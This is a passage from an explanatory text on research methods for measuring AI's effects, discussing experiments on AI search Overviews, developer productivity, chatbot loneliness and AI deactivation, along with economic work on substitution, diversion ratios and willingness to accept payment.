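| Searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |

The clicks are organic, meaning clicks on unpaid links to other websites. Google had an Overview for about 42% of searches, and showing it cut clicks by 38%. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. The third row of the table is a placebo test. It covers searches with no Overview, where the extension changed nothing, and the two groups' clicks were about equal, as expected. The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding an Overview lower down made no difference, although Google may place Overviews lower for different kinds of question.

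Hiding Overviews did not significantly change the number of searches, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 22 fewer searches per person to 12 more. Across all searches, Overviews cut clicks per search by about 19%. Clicks per person fell by only about 15%, because people who saw Overviews also searched slightly more. If that increase in searches is real and not chance, it makes up for some of the clicks websites lose, as in Duch-Brown and colleagues' model.

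The result also gives a rough check on the fall of about 5% in English Wikipedia's search visits after the American launch. If Americans make 40% of those visits, 42% of their searches have an Overview, and an Overview cuts clicks by 38%, the expected fall is 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.38, or about 6%. The two figures agree partly by luck, because Google showed Overviews less often in 2024. A 5% fall would have required Overviews on about a third of the American searches that could lead to Wikipedia, which is possible, but nobody has measured that share.

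People in both groups were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easy to get. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. But more than 95% of people in each group either noticed no change in their search results or weren't sure. If an Overview saves 20 seconds, hiding it on 41 searches adds about 14 minutes to a person's searching over two weeks, which few people would notice or mention in a survey. Time on the results page would be a better measure. Agarwal and Sen registered it as a main outcome before the experiment, but their April 2026 draft doesn't report it.

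Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed clicked 0.36 times per search, less than either of the other groups, and rated their searches lower. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed were probably the ones who minded AI Mode least. The average rating would probably have been even lower if nobody had left.

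### Developers who thought AI made them faster

An experiment can also randomise tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 developers and 246 tasks from the developers' own open-source projects. The developers first described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Each developer did some tasks with AI and others without, so differences in skill between developers matter little. Because the developers described each task before the toss, AI could not change what counted as a task.

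The measure was

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts consulted for the study had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

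The slowdown is a historical result, measured with the AI tools of February to June 2025 among people who had worked on the same large projects for five years on average. More than half of them had never used the main AI editor before. The trial is still evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

In August 2025, METR began another trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates are probably too low because some developers refused to work without AI or withheld tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

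Withholding a few tasks from an experiment can greatly change the measured saving. A developer might have ten two-hour tasks, four of which AI would halve and six of which it wouldn't speed up. AI would then save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four suitable tasks, the experiment covers 14 hours of work and AI saves one of them, or 7%, which is about a third of the true figure.

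Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task took when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks also discouraged people from taking part.

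METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would measure behaviour in an unusual week. If the researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the experiment no longer covers the work they would choose, and AI changes which work people choose. Randomising developers rather than tasks would partly solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, since half would have to give up AI entirely.

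### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which determined whether the person typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

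People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and some chose to spend far longer. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become both lonelier and a heavier user, and adjusting for answers from the first day can't correct for that.

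The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The questions the team registered in advance, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were all about differences between kinds of chatbot or kinds of conversation.

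Even those comparisons have a weakness, because the main estimates hold daily minutes constant although the kind of chatbot affected those minutes. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. This is the "bad control" problem again, and comparing the groups directly would have avoided it. The estimated differences are small in any case, with voice users 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, or about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start.

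Two trials of companion chatbots included a group without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant difference in loneliness or social health over three weeks between chatbot users and people who played word games instead, though the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that chatbot users were less lonely than the control group on four of seven days.

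The two results are compatible because the second trial measured loneliness straight after each chat. A pleasant conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour without changing how lonely they are that month. The second trial also analysed only people who completed all seven days. If those who disliked the chatbot left early, the remaining users would look better off than a random group.

### Paying people to give up AI

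Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI assistants. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and who would accept $40 a week to go without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI for 14 days and the other 319 to give it up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

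Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That group also saw more people in person. According to the abstract, they spent more time socialising too. The average increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened over time. About 8% of people in the long group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

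Working time did not change significantly, but AI could still save time at work, because the margin of error is about 0.16 standard deviations either way. If daily working time has a standard deviation of three hours, that margin is nearly half an hour a day, more than most workers in the Census Bureau's survey said AI saved them.

Unlike the people whose Overviews disappeared, these participants knew what they had given up, and they reported their own loneliness. Someone who has just earned $80 for two weeks without AI may look for ways their life has improved. The researchers made the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day is unlikely to create the same expectations as 14. The sample also excludes anyone who would want more than $40 a week to give up AI, and they may be the people who would lose the most without it.

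Uneven dropout could also have biased the result. By the end, 86% of the long group and 74% of the control group were still answering surveys, perhaps because the control group earned only $5.71 for giving up AI. About one in seven of the people who stayed in the long group therefore has no counterpart in the control group. In the worst case, these are the people whose loneliness fell most. If changes in loneliness follow a bell curve with half the standard deviation of loneliness itself, removing them would lower the average improvement by about 0.12, enough to eliminate the whole effect. The worst case is unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting for dropout, but the effect is only 0.10, so even a modest bias would matter.

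Imperfect compliance also makes the size of the effect harder to estimate. Among those who finished, 81% of the long group kept to the rules. Dividing the estimate by 0.81 would raise it to about 0.12, but this would overcorrect, much like the 3.6 hours for Copilot, because someone who opened ChatGPT once on the tenth day had still gone nine days without it.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the long group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. If AI use itself makes people lonelier, the gap should shrink once they return to it, unless they use it less or keep the social habits they formed. The long group reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. New habits, participants' expectations or uneven dropout could explain the lasting effect.

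### Removing AI is not the reverse of introducing it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants, comparing people who had just lost AI with people who never had it. One group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

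| Final problems, without AI | Experiment 1 (fractions) | Experiment 2 (fractions) | Experiment 3 (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap because it excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants reach that cutoff. The second experiment excluded people based on a pretest without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipped problems was no longer significant.

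Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. In the second experiment, it was most common among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers, although these people chose how to use the AI and may have been less keen from the start. Lower scores could also come from less practice, because the control group had just worked through about a dozen problems unaided. Under either explanation, people who have just lost AI are a poor guide to how people who never had it would behave.

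With a third potential outcome, the difference is easy to see. Take the scores from the second experiment and imagine that people solve 95% of the final problems if they keep the AI:

- Keeps AI: 95%
- Never had AI: 77%
- Had AI and lost it: 71%

Giving AI to new users raises the score by 18 points, and taking it away from existing users lowers it by 24. The extra 6 points are an effect of withdrawal, so using the result of a removal study as a measure of what AI adds will overstate the benefit in this case.

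We don't know how long the 6 points would last. Participants had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterwards, and lost no money by skipping. Someone who gives up AI for a month might recover within days, or might have forgotten skills over two years of use that take more than a month to return.

Introduction studies have the opposite weakness. New users are still learning the tool, as the METR developers were with their unfamiliar editor, so an early estimate may be below what experienced users gain. Where both problems apply, the long-run benefit would lie between the removal and introduction estimates, but researchers can't count on this because novelty can also inflate results in the first weeks of use.

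In the loneliness experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. This is a hint that habits matter. If AI gradually replaces small requests to other people, a four-week trial with new users would miss most of the effect. However, account age was not randomised, and people who opened accounts early may differ in other ways.

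For newer AI tools, removal will increasingly be the only practical design, as so few people remain to whom researchers can introduce a chatbot.

### Other tools and other people

Control groups that lack the tool under study usually still have access to some AI. Most workers in the Copilot experiment could also use ChatGPT, so the two-hour change in email time is the effect of adding Copilot when other chatbots are available. METR's developers could still use search engines, some with AI built in, on tasks where AI was forbidden.

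People given AI can also affect the control group. Suppose half the workers in an office have Copilot. They each save two hours a week on email, but their longer messages together add half an hour of reading for everyone in the office. Both groups do the extra reading, so the experiment still finds a saving of two hours. If the company then gives everybody Copilot, the extra reading doubles to an hour and the real saving is one hour. An experiment can also underestimate the saving. If Copilot users share meeting summaries with colleagues who don't have it, the control group saves time too and the gap shrinks.

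Such spillovers were hard to detect in the Copilot experiment, where the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues compared workers with many and few such colleagues and found no significant differences, but even in the group with many, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. They think email changed and meetings didn't because people can reorganise their inbox alone but need others' agreement to shorten a meeting. If so, a company-wide rollout could have quite different effects from the experiment.

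Researchers can randomise whole teams or firms so that colleagues get the tool together, but this makes the estimates less precise. If a lottery split 66 firms evenly, only 33 would have Copilot, and a merger or layoffs at one of them could noticeably shift the average. As a compromise, researchers can give licences to a tenth of the workers in some teams and nine-tenths in others, then check whether workers without licences behave differently between the two groups of teams.

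Some spillovers affect people outside the experiment. When a participant in the loneliness study asks a colleague a question instead of ChatGPT, the colleague loses ten minutes and perhaps enjoys the company, but the study records neither. Hiding Overviews from 374 people also doesn't change what websites publish. If Google removed Overviews for everybody, publishers would get more visitors and might write more, which would change what people find when they search.

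## Working out which activity AI replaced

Even a perfect estimate of AI's average effect can hide what AI replaced. Suppose people take one task a week to a chatbot. Without it, 70% of them would have searched the web, and the chatbot saves each of these people 10 minutes. The other 30% would not have done the task at all, and now spend 15 minutes on it. The average effect on their time is

0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 15 = −2.5 minutes

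The average saving was 2.5 minutes, but nobody's week changed by that amount. If the chatbot had replaced one search for every user and saved each of them 2.5 minutes, the average would be the same, but search engines would lose 100 searches for every 100 users instead of 70.

### Children who would have gone to another preschool

Economists ran into this problem with Head Start, the US government's free preschool programme for poor families. In 2002 a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants got access. The children who won scored higher on tests at first, but the gains soon faded, and many commentators concluded that Head Start didn't work. In *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, Kline and Walters (2015) looked at where the children who lost the lottery had gone instead.

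| First year of the experiment | Offered a place | Not offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82% | 14% |
| Another preschool | 8% | 32% |
| No preschool | 10% | 55% |

The offer moved about 23 children in 100 out of other preschools and 45 in 100 out of home care. About 34% of the compliers (23 of every 69, before rounding) would therefore have gone to preschool anyway. The LATE is a weighted average over the alternatives that compliers gave up:

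LATE = S × (effect compared with another preschool) + (1 − S) × (effect compared with home care)

S is the share of compliers who came from other preschools. In the chatbot example, S is the share who gave up a web search. Its value is 0.7, and the two effects are −10 and +15.

The lottery lets us estimate S and the LATE, which was a gain of 0.247 standard deviations in first-year test scores, but not the two effects on the right, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. If Head Start were exactly as good as other preschools, the first effect would be zero and the second about 0.37. If other preschools taught children nothing, both could be 0.247. Kline and Walters use further information to estimate large gains for children who would have stayed at home and small ones for those who would have attended another preschool.

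Kline and Walters still think the average is useful. A government considering offering more places by lottery needs it, because the new places would draw children from the same mix of alternatives. But the government also needs S. Many of the other preschools receive public money, so each child who moves from one of them to Head Start saves the government some of the cost of the programme. Counting those savings raised Kline and Walters' estimate of the ratio of benefits to costs from about one to nearly two. A company that buys AI licences has a similar reason to find out whether staff stop using other software that it pays for.

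Older studies, which mostly compared Head Start with home care, had found larger and longer-lasting benefits, possibly because fewer competing programmes existed then. The measured effect of a chatbot could shrink in the same way between 2023 and 2026 even if the chatbot improved, because a search engine with AI Overviews is a better alternative than one without.

### Separating the two effects

To estimate each effect, researchers need something that changes the mix of alternatives. Suppose the people in the chatbot example are office workers, and a second group consists of pensioners, of whom only 40% would have searched the web. If the two effects are the same in both groups, the pensioners' average is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 15 = +5 minutes. Researchers who know the shares and the averages can now solve two equations:

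0.7a + 0.3b = −2.5

0.4a + 0.6b = 5

The solution, a = −10 and b = 15, is correct, but it depends on the strong assumption that the effects are the same in both groups. If pensioners search more slowly and the chatbot saves them 20 minutes instead of 10, their average is +1, and the same calculation gives a = −6 and b = 5.7. Both values are wrong for both groups.

Kline and Walters use a more flexible version of this idea. The Head Start offer moved different kinds of household out of different arrangements, and they combine those differences with a model of how families choose. Their method allows for different gains among children who differ in unrecorded ways, but the results still depend on the model being roughly right.

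With AI, researchers can also ask people before the lottery what they would do without the tool, then estimate the effect separately for those who name a search engine and those who say they wouldn't bother. Randomisation makes the comparison within each group fair even if some people predict their behaviour badly, but wrong predictions would mix the groups and bring the two estimates closer together.

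### Control groups that find their own substitute

Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, studied a classroom training programme that admitted people by lottery. They found that people who were turned away often trained elsewhere, while some of those admitted dropped out. Training may still be useful even if the programme does no better than its close substitutes.

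The same error is easy to make with workplace AI. Suppose a licensed assistant saves 2.2 hours a week and a free chatbot saves 2 hours. A company gives half its staff the assistant, everybody who gets it uses it, and 70% of the others use the free chatbot. The two groups differ by 2.2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.8 hours. That is the average weekly saving per person from giving staff the assistant, which is what the company needs to know when deciding whether to buy it, but AI as a whole saves its users at least 2 hours.

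Dividing by the difference in AI use doesn't fix the problem. All of the first group use some kind of AI and 70% of the second do, so the estimate for compliers is 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7 hours, more than either tool saves. The estimate is too high because the licence brought 30 people in 100 to AI and gave the other 70 a slightly better version, but the calculation attributes the whole gain to the 30.

### Why heavy users of both tools mislead

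Without an experiment, it can be hard to tell even whether two products replace each other. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more search engine pages in weeks when they also used a chatbot, which makes the two look like *complements*, products that raise demand for each other. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, found the same pattern in a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003. People who read the Washington Post's website were more likely to read the printed paper. A model that treated this pattern as evidence that the two were complements implied that the website added $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits.

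Some people like news enough to read a newspaper's print and online editions even if each makes the other less useful. Counting the people who read both therefore can't establish whether the editions are complements. Gentzkow shows that the same data could fit products that are nearly perfect substitutes or nearly perfect complements, depending on how closely people's tastes for the two are related.

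He corrects for this partly by using variables that make the website easier to read without making the printed paper more attractive, such as internet access at work. If the website encouraged people to read the paper, those with access at work should read more print. When he used such variables as instruments, the positive link between reading the website and reading print turned negative.

Repeated choices by the same person can also help show which activity AI replaced. Suppose two women each use a chatbot and a search engine on two days out of four. The first uses both tools on Monday and Wednesday and neither on Tuesday and Thursday. The second uses the chatbot on Monday and Wednesday and the search engine on Tuesday and Thursday. Their totals are identical, but the tools look like complements for the first woman and substitutes for the second.

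With both corrections, Gentzkow estimated that the website reduced the printed paper's readership by 27,000 a day, or 1.5%, and its profits by $5.5 million a year. The website had about 406,000 readers a day, so the paper lost roughly one reader for every 15 online, which means the two were weak substitutes. Pires et al. (2025), in *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway*, also separate shared tastes from real substitution and find that pairs of newspapers are overwhelmingly substitutes.

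The instruments are open to doubt, since people who love news may be more willing to pay for a fast connection at home. Gentzkow's conclusion held when he did not rely on home connections and when he added detailed controls for occupation. For chatbots, the repeated choices are harder to interpret because a person with a difficult task will use every tool on the same day, which looks like complementarity. Gentzkow allowed for days when all newspapers are more interesting, but he needed the instruments to distinguish such days from complementarity. A comparable instrument for AI might be a university's decision to buy chatbot accounts for all its students, which would make chatbots easier to use without improving search engines.

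### Where the minutes go when an app disappears

Removing a product by lottery avoids the problem of shared tastes. Economists summarise the result with *diversion ratios*:

diversion ratio from A to B = (time on B without A − time on B with A) / time on A when it is available

The woman who spent 60 minutes a week with a chatbot would otherwise have spent 25 of them on a search engine and 10 watching television. The diversion ratio from the chatbot is therefore 25/60, or 42%, for search and 10/60, or 17%, for television.

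The largest removal experiments concern social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day. Those who deactivated reported spending less time on other social media and other online activities, and more time on activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also spent 15% less time on news, so they did not replace the news they had been getting from Facebook.

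A much larger experiment had a different result. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. A random 27% gave up their platform for six weeks and the rest for one week. Software that recorded which apps people used on their phones showed that most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram went to other apps. The earlier study had relied on people's own estimates, which are a poor guide to time on a phone. People may also have had fewer things to do offline in the autumn of 2020, during the pandemic.

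Better measurement can't be the whole explanation, because another experiment with software on people's phones found the opposite. In the spring of 2021, Aridor blocked Instagram on 124 people's phones and YouTube on another 127 for one or two weeks, and left 123 people's phones alone (*Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, 2022). Most participants came from university lists of volunteers for experiments.

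| Estimated share of the freed time | Instagram blocked | YouTube blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 82% (26% to 94%) | 93% (71% to 95%) |
| Facebook | 7% | 4% |
| TikTok | 8% | 3% |
| Instagram | – | 5% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are too wide to give a firm figure, but the Instagram interval excludes the possibility that all the freed time stays on the phone. Students with laptops may have behaved differently from the adults in the 2020 experiment, and a week or two is a short time to find a replacement app. A diversion ratio may therefore depend on who loses the product, when and for how long.

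Time off the phone may still be spent online. Aridor's participants could open the blocked service on a computer, and a browser extension recorded about 9 extra minutes a day of YouTube there. That estimate is imprecise, but it would account for about a fifth of the time freed on the phone. Aridor (2025) concludes in the published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, that people also turned substantially to activities away from screens. The time-use questions in the earlier version could not establish which ones.

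Blocking YouTube raised time on social media, but blocking Instagram did not clearly raise time on video apps. Aridor suggests this is because app store categories group together apps that people use for different purposes. In his survey, 92% of TikTok users said they used it mainly for entertainment, while 58% of Snapchat users said they used it mainly to communicate. Chatbots have even more uses, so someone who lost access to one might use a search engine for recipes, a colleague's help for spreadsheets and nothing in its place for poems.

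These ratios describe what happens when everybody loses a product, including its most devoted users. A price rise or a tighter limit on free messages would drive away only the users who cared least about the product, and they may switch to different alternatives than devoted users would. A study that blocks ChatGPT therefore doesn't predict where people would go if OpenAI showed them more advertisements.

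### When replacing ten minutes takes forty

Diversion ratios are harder to use for AI than for social media. Losing an hour of Instagram leaves a person with an hour to fill, but losing a chatbot may leave them with less free time than before, because the old way of doing the task is slower. The woman who drafted a letter of complaint in 10 minutes would need 40 minutes by hand. Blocking the chatbot frees 10 minutes but adds 40 minutes of writing, so the other 30 minutes must come from something else, perhaps television. The diversion ratio to writing is then 40/10, or 400%, and the ratio to television is −300%.

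The two ratios still add up to 100%, but the usual corrections would hide what happened. Aridor sets negative ratios to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, because his estimates could come out negative by chance. That is reasonable for Instagram, but for the letter it would give ratios of 100% for writing and 0% for television, and the half-hour the chatbot saved would disappear from the results. Studies of AI should report the change in minutes for every activity, including those that shrink.

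### What time online pushed out

Before anyone ran removal experiments, time diaries gave a rough picture of what the internet had displaced. Wallsten (2015), in *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?*, used about 124,000 diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2011. He estimated how much less time people spent on everything else for each extra minute of computer leisure, a category that excludes games and email. Scaled up to an hour, the results are:

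| Activity | Minutes lost per extra hour of computer leisure |
|---|---|
| Other leisure, about half of it television and video | 17 |
| Work | 16 |
| Sleep | 7 |
| Travel | 6 |
| Housework and similar activities | 4 |
| Education | 4 |
| Everything else | 5 |

The losses add up to an hour because a diary day always has 24 hours, and they would do so even if the internet had changed nobody's behaviour. Someone at home with a cold will work less, travel less and browse more, and the diary will look as if browsing had displaced work. Forman (2015), in *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"*, objects more generally that the estimates compare different people and so can't show cause and effect, and Wallsten accepts this. Forman also notes that the category covers only about 13 minutes a day, when another source put home internet use at nearly two hours a day.

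The list is still a useful warning about what to measure. More than two-thirds of the lost time came from activities other than leisure, and a study that tracked only screens would have missed nearly all of that time.

### What people would accept to give it up

Wallsten was mainly concerned with the value of the internet, which some economists had estimated by multiplying the hours people spent online by their hourly wage. He objected that an hour on a newspaper's website adds value only to the extent that it is better than an hour with the printed paper, since people would have read the news anyway.

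Researchers can deal with this by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without a product, because people subtract the value of the next best alternative themselves. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson ask this question about generative AI. The answer depends on what people would have to give up. Suppose a woman values her usual chatbot at $50 a month, a rival chatbot at $45, and a search engine for the same tasks at $20. She would give up her usual chatbot for $5, because she could switch to the rival, but she would want $30 to give up all chatbots. If researchers asked separately about each chatbot she uses and added up the answers, they would greatly underestimate what AI is worth to her.

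These answers are in dollars, so they don't show how people's use of time changed. The $30 could represent two hours saved on paperwork or an enjoyable evening of conversation that took up two extra hours. The answers can also change with experience. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, Allcott and colleagues based real offers on the answers, which gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. Users wanted an average of $180 to give up the site for four weeks, and half of them wanted $100 or less. After four weeks without Facebook, people asked for up to 14% less to stay away for another four.

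People may also use a product more than they would like to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) attributes 31% of its participants' social media use to self-control problems. The resulting loss was small compared with the value people put on the product. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. The figure for AI may be different, especially for companion chatbots.

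### An experiment for AI

A good experiment on what AI replaces could combine most of these methods. It would recruit regular chatbot users and, before any random draw, ask them what they would do without AI for each of their usual tasks and how much they would need to be paid to give it up. A random half would go without all chatbots for the whole study, and the other half for a single day, as in the AI removal experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. Software on phones and computers would record time spent on chatbots, search engines, messaging, video and other sites, and would hide AI Overviews, as Agarwal and Sen's browser extension did.

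Participants would also fill in full-day diaries, to cover the time they spend away from screens.

The main guide to how long a period without AI should last is how slowly digital habits fade. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people paid for three weeks to use less social media cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used it 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If AI habits faded at that last rate, losing about a third of their remaining strength every three weeks, about 40% would be left after six weeks and 16% after twelve. Twelve weeks without AI would therefore be a sensible minimum, though it would not undo years of lost practice.

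The sample size depends mainly on the diaries. The calculations below assume that researchers want the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of 15 minutes a day, which is roughly how much time workers in the Census Bureau's survey said AI saved them. They also assume that daily leisure has a standard deviation of four hours, with half the variance coming from differences between people and half from differences between one person's days.

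| Design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| One diary per person | 4,000 |
| Six diaries before the removal and six during it | 670 |
| The same, with a separate estimate for an alternative that 30% of people name | 2,200 |
| The same, if 80% keep to the rules and 15% drop out | 4,100 |

Repeated diaries greatly reduce the sample needed because each person serves as their own baseline, but estimating the effect separately for each alternative activity loses most of that gain. The full study would need about 8,200 people. Paying half of them $40 a week for twelve weeks, the rate in the AI removal experiment, would cost about $2 million before any diaries or software. The study would also leave out everyone who wanted more than $40 a week. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, 39% of users asked for at least $102 to stop using the site for four weeks.

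No study has come close to this. The experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues used the right treatment but was far too small and too short. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment had more than enough people and recorded their phone use for six weeks. It was possible partly because Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the researchers and switched off the accounts itself. An AI company could do the same for its own chatbot but not for its rivals', so the experiment would mostly measure how many people switch to another chatbot.
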